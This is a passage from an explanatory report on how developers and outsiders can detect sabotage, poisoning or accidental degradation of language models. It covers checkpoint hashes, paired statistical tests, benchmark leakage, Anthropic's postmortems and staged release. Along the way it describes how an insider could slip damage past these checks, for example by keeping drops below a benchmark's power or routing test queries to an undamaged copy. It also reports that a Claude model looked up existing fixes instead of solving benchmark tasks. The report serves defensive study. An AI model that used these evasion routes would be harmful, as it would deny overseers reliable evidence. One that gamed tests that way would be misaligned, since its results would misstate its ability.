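Banerjee and Aarne say that sabotage would show, because the developer can compare the weights with its saved checkpoints. They are right about finished weights, and variation between runs doesn't weaken their argument. Someone who measures the same weights twice, on the same text and with the same software, should get almost exactly the same loss, so even a rise of 0.003 would show that something had changed.

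Tampering in the middle of a run is harder to see, because the weights and the loss are changing anyway. Heavy damage would cause a jump in the loss that might be mistaken for an ordinary spike in an unstable run, although further training would probably repair some of the damage. Narrow damage might not cause a visible jump. If 1% of the validation text is about chemistry and the loss on that part rises by 0.3, the overall loss rises by only 0.003, which is no more than the variation between seeds in some of these experiments. Measuring validation loss separately for each subject would make narrow damage much easier to find.

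Loss is also a less reliable sign of sabotage during post-training, which is meant to change how a model writes and may make even an unsabotaged model worse at predicting ordinary web text. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated tests on every checkpoint, including those saved during post-training.

These records help only if someone checks them, as Banerjee himself points out. He says he wouldn't be surprised if AI developers were moving so fast that they skipped the checks, but gives no evidence of how often companies do them. The engineers at Marin and Hugging Face did check their records, but they were working on open projects and wanted others to learn from their mistakes. An insider who can edit the weights may also be able to edit the recorded loss, so the records need as much protection as the weights.

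### Checksums and signed checkpoints

A checksum, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file. With a good cryptographic hash, changing one weight produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore record a checkpoint's hash and recalculate it later to check whether the file has changed, without running the model.

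An intruder could defeat this by replacing both the checkpoint and the recorded hash, and signatures are meant to prevent that. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, without which nobody can sign a new hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Banerjee and Aarne want the signed record to include the sources of the training data, the training settings and the test results. They also want more than one person to approve a model before it goes into use, which would make it harder for a single insider to sign a bad one.

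Checksums work only for files that should stay the same. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no correct hash to compare them with. Saving everything at every step would leave a full record but take a lot of storage. Marin's model had 32 billion weights and took 192,000 steps to train. At two bytes per weight, one copy takes 64 gigabytes, and a copy from every step would take about 12 million gigabytes, not counting the gradients and other data that an auditor might want.

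Developers could also make training exactly repeatable. An auditor could then start from one checkpoint, run the recorded code on the recorded data and check whether the result matched the next checkpoint. At present, training usually isn't repeatable, partly because processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Repeating the whole run would also double the computation. An auditor who repeated a random tenth of it would have only a one in ten chance of including the stretch in which someone had altered the weights.

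Neither checking signatures nor repeating the training run exactly would expose poisoned data. If the data is poisoned before training begins, the developer's own code produces the damaged weights, the developer signs them, and the weights pass every later check.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend separate protections for data, including storage that nobody can overwrite, a log of every filter and change, and a record of each page's web address and date. Such records could expose an insider who replaced or deleted files after the company collected them, but not a page that was already poisoned when the crawler found it. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting documents that the filters should catch. If these get through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

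It is unclear how many companies do any of this. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Forethought treats tamper-proof tracking of training data and protection against model swaps as separate measures, and suspects that frontier companies do neither reliably. This is an outsider's guess, made in what Forethought calls a rough research note.

### When no clean version exists

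Most of these checks compare the model with something the developer trusts, such as an earlier checkpoint, a hash or a forecast. If the data was poisoned from the start, these references may be damaged too. No score suddenly falls, because the poison affected the model from the beginning. A forecast based on small runs that used the same data already includes some of the harm, so the large run may match it. Validation loss can also mislead. If the validation text comes from the same poisoned sources, a model that learns to predict the poison will have a lower loss.

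Sabotage leaves the developer with a disappointing model, which is a common result in AI research. Marin's finished model scored 15.3 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 36.3 for Qwen 2.5 32B, a model of similar size. An earlier version had scored 10.4. The team had no reason to think that contaminated data caused that score, and suggested that the version's weakness in maths might have other causes. A different mix of training data is a much more likely explanation than sabotage, of which there is no sign. But if an open project with detailed records can publish a weak result without knowing exactly why, a company could easily mistake sabotage for unsuccessful research.

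SmolLM3's engineers came close to this situation. They had used the faulty code in smaller tests of the 3-billion-weight model, and the results made sense to them because all the tests shared the same fault. They discovered the problem only because SmolLM2 had not used that code.

A developer without such a model could partly make up for it by training small models on data from an independent source, or on an archived copy of its own data from before the suspected attack, and comparing them with small models trained on the current data. However, results from small models can be wrong for larger ones. The shuffled pages in Mohri and colleagues' experiments harmed a small model and helped a larger one, and Hugging Face warns against testing data on models that are too small. The developer could also compare its model with other companies' models, but these differ in so many ways that only a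 large gap in performance would be informative.

### Tracing a drop to its cause

If a developer finds a drop in performance, it makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to check. The test itself comes first, then the serving system, the weights, the code and finally the data.

A developer can check the test by rerunning it on an older, unchanged model. If that model's score has also fallen, the test is probably at fault. Changing the format of the questions also takes little effort, but the result needs careful interpretation. An early version of Marin's model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K with one standard prompt, and much better with another. The team found that GSM8K test questions had got into the training data in the second format. The first format includes special annotations for calculations, and the model had come to assign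 these a very low probability, which seemed to spoil its answers.

Next, the developer can run the same weights on a separate, trusted system. If the score recovers, the serving system is the likely cause. If it doesn't, a checksum will show whether these are the weights that training produced.

Older checkpoints may show when a model's performance dropped. The developer can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on, which takes about eight tests for 200 checkpoints. This works only if the drop happened at a definite time, and SmolLM3 had its fault from the first step. If there is a last good checkpoint, the developer can repeat the training from it. If the drop comes back, the code or the data probably caused it. If it doesn't, the likely causes are a hardware fault, chance or tampering with the weights.

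A company would check its code before its data because it normally has a record of every code change and can test the changes one at a time. Hugging Face's engineers had already tested their changes to the model's design and data, so they mainly suspected tensor parallelism, which splits a model across several processors. They trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with and without tensor parallelism, keeping everything else the same. The version that used it had a higher loss and lower benchmark scores. The code was giving every processor the same random seed, so parts of the model that should have started with independent random weights did not.

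The team found and fixed the error within a day of noticing the gap, then restarted the run, discarding a trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens of training. The search was quick because the team had already run experiments that ruled out other causes. Dobson reports in *What training a world-class LLM looks like* that experiments and debugging took over 160,000 hours of processor time, more than half as much as the final run. A saboteur could have used the same error effectively, because it was a single bad line of code that slowed learning and left the loss curve looking normal.

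Training data takes the most compute to test. The direct method is to retrain the model without one source and see whether the lost ability returns. The last phase of Marin's training originally used 19 sources and about 1.07 trillion tokens. Repeating that phase 19 times, leaving out a different source each time, would take about 20 trillion tokens, more than three times the total used to train the model. The Marin team instead repeated the phase once, with cleaner maths data and better shuffling, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. Because the team made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

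Shorter runs take less compute. To choose data for the later stages of SmolLM3, Hugging Face took a checkpoint from about 7 trillion tokens into training and trained it further on different mixtures for 50 billion tokens each. Nineteen runs of that length would use just under a trillion tokens. But they would show only what a source does late in training, and wouldn't undo any harm it had already done. Ordinary variation between runs could also hide small effects. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average benchmark score of a model with 3 billion weights varied by half a point across three seeds.

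Data attribution tries to find the responsible examples without retraining. In a simple version, the investigator calculates the gradient g(x) for a training example x and the gradient g(t) for a test question t. A small training step on x, with step size η, changes the loss on t by approximately

−η × g(x) · g(t)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If the change is positive, training on x made the model worse at t. The investigator can then rank the training examples by how much each one hurt the model's performance on the questions it now gets wrong.

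Calculating an example's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it, so doing this for the whole dataset would take roughly as much as the original run. The formula also describes only one small step, whereas a real run has many thousands. A million examples that each did a tiny amount of harm might not stand out individually, and no ranking can include good examples that someone deleted. Banerjee and Aarne consider data auditing in general significantly underdeveloped.

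Banerjee also suggests running the entire training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. This could expose a backdoor, because the trigger would be somewhere in the data. It would take a lot of compute, and it seems less useful against sabotage, since a model that is slightly worse at everything has no trigger to find.

Access logs can narrow the search and may point to a person. If performance began to drop between two checkpoints, the developer can look up who changed the code, data or weights in that period. If the poisoned data came from the web, the records show only which website it came from. An insider's changes may look like normal work, and an insider with enough access could delete the log entries unless the company stores them where nobody can alter or delete them.

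Even a complete log may not show whether someone intended the damage. The GSM8K questions got into Marin's training data through an old copy of a dataset, which stayed in use after the team had corrected the program that prepared the dataset. If someone had left that copy there on purpose, the log could look the same. Signs of concealment, such as deleted entries or code that differs from the version colleagues had approved, would be better evidence of sabotage than the damage.

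## How large must a drop be before a benchmark can tell it from chance?

Benchmark scores vary by chance even when the model hasn't changed, so a developer has to know that a drop is real before tracing its cause. If two versions answer separate sets of 500 items, the gap has to reach about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If they answer the same 500 items and mostly get the same ones right and wrong, a gap of about 2 points can be enough. Reliably detecting a one-point drop takes thousands of items in either case.

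### Standard error, false alarms and power

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks a model could face, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of that variation. For a model that gets a share p of n unrelated items right,

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a model with 80% true accuracy, the standard error on a 500-item benchmark is about 1.8 points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy about 95% of the time, so this model will usually score between 76.5% and 83.5%.

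If the developer tests the old version on one set of 500 items and the new version on another, both scores vary:

SE of the difference = √(SE_old² + SE_new²) ≈ 2.5 points

A false alarm is a test result that shows a change when there was none. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of one, which here means ignoring any gap smaller than 1.96 × 2.5, or about 5 points. Power is the chance that the test detects a real drop. If the new version's true accuracy is 79%, the power is only about 6%. A saboteur who knew that a company judged its releases this way could lower accuracy by a point with little risk of detection, and even one point per step matters a great deal on long tasks.

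To get 80% power at the 5% level, the developer needs this many items for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_old × (1 − p_old) + p_new × (1 − p_new)) / δ²

δ is the fall to be detected, 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power. For a fall from 80% to 79%, n is about 25,600.

### Giving both versions the same items

The developer can do much better by giving both versions the same items, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Only the items on which the versions disagree carry any information about which is better. Call the number that only the old version gets right b, and the number that only the new version gets right c. The fall in the score is (b − c)/n. If the versions disagree on a share d of the items, the developer needs

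n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

If the old and new versions disagree on 5% of items and accuracy falls by 1 point, a benchmark needs about 3,900 items to detect the drop. On average, the new version would get 117 items wrong that the old one got right, and 78 right that the old one got wrong.

| True fall from 80% | Items per version, separate sets | Items, same set, 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
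| 0.5 points | 101,400 | 15,700 |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 3,900 |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 970 |
| 3 points | 2,900 | 430 |

Pairing saves more items when the two versions are more alike. If they disagree on 20% of items, detecting a 1-point fall takes about 15,700 items. Pairing therefore works better for comparing a model in use with a trusted copy of itself than for comparing one generation with the next. A saboteur could try to hide a loss by making the model change many answers both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, but so many changes would be a sign that someone had altered it.

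McNemar's test, published in 1947, decides whether b is too much larger than c to be chance. Its statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

At the 5% level, a statistic above 3.84 counts as a real difference. With 117 losses and 78 gains, the statistic is 7.8. On 500 items, the same model would typically lose 15 and gain 10, which gives a statistic of 1. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and 25 disagreements would include 15 or more losses about 21% of the time. To pass the threshold with 25 disagreements, the developer would need at least 18 losses against 7 gains, a net fall of 2.2 points.

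*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply these old methods to language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, advises researchers to report standard errors, analyse score differences question by question, and calculate before a test whether it has enough questions. In one example, which uses assumed rather than measured variances, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Many benchmarks have fewer, including HumanEval, a well-known programming test with 164.

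### What a paired test caught in practice

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies an exact, one-sided McNemar's test to changes that companies make to run models faster or more cheaply. Its main suite has six benchmarks totaling 25,282 items.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was first rerun under four conditions that shouldn't affect its ability: the same command, different serving software, one processor instead of eight, and another type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items changed from right to wrong or back, because tiny rounding differences can change one token and then everything after it. The test flagged none of the four, which was correct.

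They then tested 13 compressed or pruned versions of several models. The table shows some of the results. The p-value is the chance of a drop at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equally good.

| Version | Fall in points | Items that changed | p-value, all items pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, run again | None | 1.3% | 63% |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | None | 8.7% | 60% |
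| Llama 8B, 8-bit working memory | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.002% |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | Almost zero |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit working memory | 0.29 | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 | 4.2% | 0.001% |

The evidence for the 0.29-point fall is weaker than Kübler and colleagues suggest when they say that the method can confidently identify a fall of 0.3 points. They flagged a version if any of three tests gave a p-value below 5%, so the false alarm rate could in theory be as high as 15%. With 13 versions, an occasional false alarm would be unsurprising. The evidence for the 0.61-point fall is far stronger.

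One of the three tests pools all the items and is best at finding a loss spread over many tasks. Another uses the largest standardised drop on any single benchmark, so it would be more useful against a saboteur who had targeted one ability. The third combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks and is a compromise between the other two.

A statistically significant result shows that a drop is real but doesn't explain it. The 70B model's score fell from 57% to 18% in its 4-bit version, but the drop was much smaller when Kübler and colleagues spot-checked it with different serving software. They suspected a bug in the original software.

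The test can also be shortened by removing items whose results don't vary. In ten runs of the original model on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test with 12,032 items, 5,604 items never changed between right and wrong. Removing such items nearly halved the test and kept 86% of the disagreements between the original model and its 4-bit version. This makes sense for compression, which adds small errors everywhere. It is riskier for detecting sabotage, because an attacker who removed one skill might make the model fail items that it had always got right.

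### When the test itself varies

A model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and fail it on the next by chance. The developer can reduce this variation by collecting several answers to each question and averaging the scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this variation was usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, with an unpaired test and one answer per question, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points before the difference could be told from chance. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4. But repeated answers only show whether a model has got worse on these particular questions. To show that it has got worse at that kind of work in general, the developer also needs enough different questions.

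Coding agents' scores vary a lot between identical runs because one early choice can change the rest of an attempt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of token choices, to zero didn't remove the variation. They calculate that, with typical variation, a developer needs nine runs of each version to detect a difference of 2 points, and 36 runs of each, or 18,000 attempts per version, to detect a difference of 1 point.

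The formulas assume that the items are independent, but a reading test may ask several questions about one passage. If 500 items consisted of 100 passages with five questions each, and a model always got all five right or all five wrong, the test would contain only 100 independent results. Its standard error at 80% accuracy would be 4 points instead of 1.8. Miller found that for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. A developer who ignored the relationship between questions would raise many false alarms.

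**Prompt format.** Bjarnason and colleagues cite research in which changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples shifted scores substantially, even though the prompt's meaning stayed the same. Marin's trouble with GSM8K was an extreme case. Using the same format for both versions removes accidental differences, but the new version may have become worse only at that format. Testing several formats helps to distinguish this from a real loss of ability.

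Many developers use another AI model, called a grader, to score answers, and a change in the grader can look like a change in the model being tested. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes having the grader regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. If its marks shift, the grader has changed, since the answers haven't. Li tested this method by replacing the grader with another model, and it correctly identified the grader as the source of the change in 60 out of 60 runs.

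**Computing resources.** An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and processing power, and a test can stop it for using too much. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares the same Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Technical failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, but this explains only part of the gain, because the model would have failed many of the crashed tasks anyway. With ample memory, the agent could also use approaches that tight limits ruled out, such as installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

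Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers document and match their set-ups. More runs can't fix a mismatch, because a version with more memory has the same advantage in every run. An insider could hide a loss of several points by giving the damaged version more memory. The developer should therefore run both versions side by side on the same machines and check that both get the same tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested two of its models, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 80% of those 477 and failed the other 23 would score about 76% on the full set.

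### Testing every day

Sabotage could happen at any time, so a developer may want to test a model every day. But each test is another chance of a false alarm. With T independent tests at a false alarm rate α, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − α)^T

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of 52 tests at the 5% level, which have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Even two tests have a chance of almost 10%, so a developer who wants no more than a 5% chance over the whole period needs to correct for repeated testing from the second test onwards. By the 14th test, at least one false alarm is more likely than not. Daily testing for a year would produce about 18 false alarms.

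The simplest correction divides the allowed false alarm rate by the number of tests. For 365 tests and a total false alarm rate of 5%, each test would use a significance level of about 0.014%. To keep 80% power at that level, the paired test in the worked example would need about 10,800 items a day instead of 3,900. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same trade-off in an experiment with 30 days of monitoring. Several detectors raised alarms on multiple days when nothing had changed, and the correction suppressed the false alarms but made the detectors less sensitive.

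A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, makes better use of the data by adding up small drops over many days. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) applies it to language models. To look only for falls, the developer calculates each day

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + z − k)

Here z is the day's drop divided by its standard error, and k is a small allowance for chance. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h.

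If both versions answer 500 new items a day and disagree on 5% of them, the standard error of the difference is 1 point. Let k be 0.5 and h be 5. While the model is healthy, z averages zero, so S tends to fall back towards zero. After a true fall of 1 point, z averages 1, so S rises by about 0.5 a day and reaches the threshold in roughly ten days. By a standard approximation, a false alarm would occur about once every two and a half years. This assumes that each day's errors are independent, which they are not if the developer compares every day's score with the same single run of the reference model. If that run was lucky, the same false drop will appear every day.

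A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays real ones. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this for models that predict patients' medical risks. In one set of trials, the highest threshold eliminated false alarms, but the average delay in the runs that detected the change rose from 1.25 to 5.25 monitoring periods. Watching many measures at once can also cause false alarms. In a simulation in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, each of 12 measures had a threshold that produced no false alarms on two healthy calibration series. On new healthy data, at least one of the 12 raised an alarm 98.5% of the time.

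Another option is an anytime-valid test, which the developer can check after every item without correcting for the repeated checks. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a fifth of the current stake on each disagreement between the versions. The stake grows by a fifth if the new version is the one that failed, and shrinks by a fifth if the old version failed. The developer raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20, because when the versions are equally good, the bets are fair and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high. With a fall of 1 point and 5% disagreement, this would take about 3,000 items on average. However, the stake shrinks during a long healthy period, so a later fall would take longer to detect. A cumulative sum avoids this problem because it never falls below zero.

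Li compared methods of this kind on scores from an AI grader. Repeating an ordinary test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. The Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the cumulative sum, stayed within its false alarm limit but detected one real change in only 8% of cases. The betting method did better on that change, although this is a single experiment with small changes in the grader.

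### Saturated and leaked benchmarks

All these calculations assume that a loss of ability lowers the score, which it may barely do on a very easy benchmark. Suppose sabotage cuts the odds of a right answer by 18% on every item. A score of 50% would fall to about 45%, which the developer could detect with about 1,600 items per version, using a different set for each. A score of 98% would fall only to about 97.6%, and detecting that would take about 18,000 items per version.

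Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models are close to its ceiling and their scores are too similar to tell apart. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores, and rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends heavily on their method, which treats each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its number of items. When they used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same rating on the five-category scale, although the ranking changed little. They also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, which fits the arithmetic above.

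A loss of capability can also go unnoticed on a benchmark if the answers have leaked. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, examined how agents solved the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8, at its Max setting, looked up the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor hid the code's history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

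If 63% of the successes were lookups, Opus worked out the answer to only about 32% of all the tasks in the open test. Damage that made it fail a tenth of the tasks it would otherwise work out would lower the open score by about 3 points and the restricted score by about 7. The open score could fall by even less if the damaged model looked up more answers. Answers that leak into the training data can have a similar effect, because a model may still remember an answer it can no longer work out.

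Faulty tasks also make a drop harder to detect. If a task rejects correct solutions, for example, a healthy model and a damaged one may both fail it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. At that rate, a developer who needed 3,900 informative tasks would have to run about 5,600.

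## How are drops caught after a model is released?

A company can catch a drop after release by giving a new version to a few users first, testing the live system and monitoring complaints. Outsiders can compare a service's answers with its earlier ones or with those of a trusted copy. Two investigations that Anthropic published in September 2025 and April 2026 provide some of the best evidence on how well this works. In both cases the damage was accidental, and users noticed it before the company's tests detected it.

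### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving system. One was a routing error. From 5 August, the system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that let the model read a million tokens at once, and these servers gave worse answers. At first the error affected about 0.8% of these requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

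Another fault, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, corrupted the output from 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. The answer to an English question could have a Thai or Chinese word in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault affected how the system chose tokens. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most probable ones. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In late August 2025 Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Without the workaround, the approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong tokens. The bug's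 effects depended on factors such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users started complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones at first, and opened an investigation only in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

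A benchmark could miss the routing error because the error may barely change the score. If 0.8% of requests go to a bad server and every one of them fails, the score falls by at most 0.8 points. For a model with 80% accuracy, it falls by 0.64 points, because a fifth of those answers would have been wrong anyway. Even a paired test would need about 9,600 items to detect a 0.64-point drop reliably, if the two versions disagreed on 5% of items. The real servers probably didn't spoil every answer. If they lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%, the overall score would fall by 0.08 points at first and by 1.6 points in the worst hour.

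Testing each group of servers separately would take far fewer test items. In the same example, about 290 per group would be enough to detect the 10-point gap between the good and bad servers.

The errors also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some people had a bad conversation from start to finish while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

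Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations didn't show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users haven't sent in as feedback, so the faults were harder to reproduce. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so engineers couldn't trace the complaints to one cause.

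The company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens.

### The Claude Code changes of spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a new round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The changes did not affect the API, through which other companies' software uses the model.

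On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium effort on most tasks, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Most of them kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

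A bug entered Claude Code on 26 March. If a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead it deleted the old reasoning at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only after an hour's pause, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

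On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's request. The line set a limit of 25 words between tool uses, and 100 words in the final answer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

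| Fault or change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Token selection | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | About 10 and 18 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
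| Limit on words | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

These times are only a rough guide to how long sabotage would last. Anthropic had announced the lower effort inside the product, so the 34 days are how long it took to change its mind. It found the problem with the word limit quickly because engineers were already investigating. The table also contains only faults that somebody found, and a saboteur would presumably avoid anything as conspicuous as Thai words in an English answer.

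According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the problems were missed because staff were using different builds of the program from the public, the reasoning bug appeared only in an unusual situation, and the tests were too narrow to show the 3% drop. Anthropic's remedies mostly address these causes. More of its staff will use the exact public build, and it will run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make the model less intelligent will reach users gradually, after a longer trial.

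Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. When it later gave the faulty code to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it could see enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 flags sound code.

Changing a system prompt is far easier than changing a model's weights, so an insider might well try it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which a modified prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

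### Staged release, live tests and user feedback

In a staged release, a company first gives a new version to a small "canary" group and compares the results with everyone else's. If nothing goes wrong for a while, more people get the new version. This is a good comparison because both versions are in use at the same time, and the old one can serve as a reference model.

Small groups reveal large problems quickly but take longer to reveal small ones. If 2% of user ratings are normally complaints and a damaged version raises this to 2.5%, the company would need about 13,800 ratings from each group to detect the change reliably. Anthropic already used canary groups in 2025, but they didn't prevent the August faults. Staged release also doesn't protect against an attacker who alters the weights or settings after everyone has the new version.

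Live tests send benchmark questions through the same route as customers' requests, so they can reveal faults in routing, hardware or settings that a test on a separate machine would miss. The test questions should look like ordinary requests, because otherwise an insider could have the system recognise them and send them to an undamaged copy of the model. Live tests cover only the situations their designers thought of. The reasoning bug, for example, appeared only after an hour's pause in the middle of a task, and few designers would think to test a coding agent that way.

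Users do think of such things, or at least come across them, so their complaints were very useful in both investigations. But complaints accumulate slowly, are hard to interpret, and are least likely where nobody is watching the model's work. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality in an automated process may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

A few users collected much better evidence. Stella Laurenzo, who works at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that the model had begun to do less research before editing code, which fits the causes that Anthropic later confirmed. The dates fit less well, because according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, she thought the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year, two months before the first of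 the three changes. Claude Code had also begun to show less of the model's reasoning, which may explain some of the decline she saw.

The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that benchmark results that also seemed to support the complaints came from different sets of tasks. He saw only small differences on the tasks the sets shared.

### Had GPT-4 become worse in 2023?

Users made similar accusations in 2023, when many believed that OpenAI was making GPT-4 "dumber". OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

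*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported large drops on several tests between March and June 2023. But as Chauvin and colleagues point out, the study compared openly different versions, so it couldn't confirm the suspicion that OpenAI had secretly changed a model.

It didn't clearly show a loss of ability either. On a test of whether numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. However, every number in the original test was prime. The March version nearly always called a number prime and the June version nearly always said it wasn't, so the scores don't show that either version could tell the difference. In the programming test, the share of answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and much more of the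 code ran once those marks were deleted.

A low score can come from changed behaviour, and a tester can check for this by changing the prompt, the settings or the way a program reads the answer. If the old performance returns, the model still has the ability. This was true when Claude Code's reasoning effort was lowered in 2026, since users could switch it back to high. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes an account run by Anthropic as saying "The models themselves didn't regress". That seems accurate, but many people never changed the setting and got worse code for a month.

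### How outsiders can tell that a model has changed

An outsider usually sees only a model's answers, so the obvious check is to run a benchmark. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why the result is weak evidence. In its tests, Llama 3 8B scored 65.4% on GSM8K, plus or minus 4.7 points, so a slightly worse copy could easily go unnoticed. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also blame a low score on that setting.

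It takes far fewer answers to ask whether the model is different than to ask whether it is worse. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and calculate

D = (average similarity among the trusted answers) + (average similarity among the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

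The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To see how large D could be by chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate D each time.

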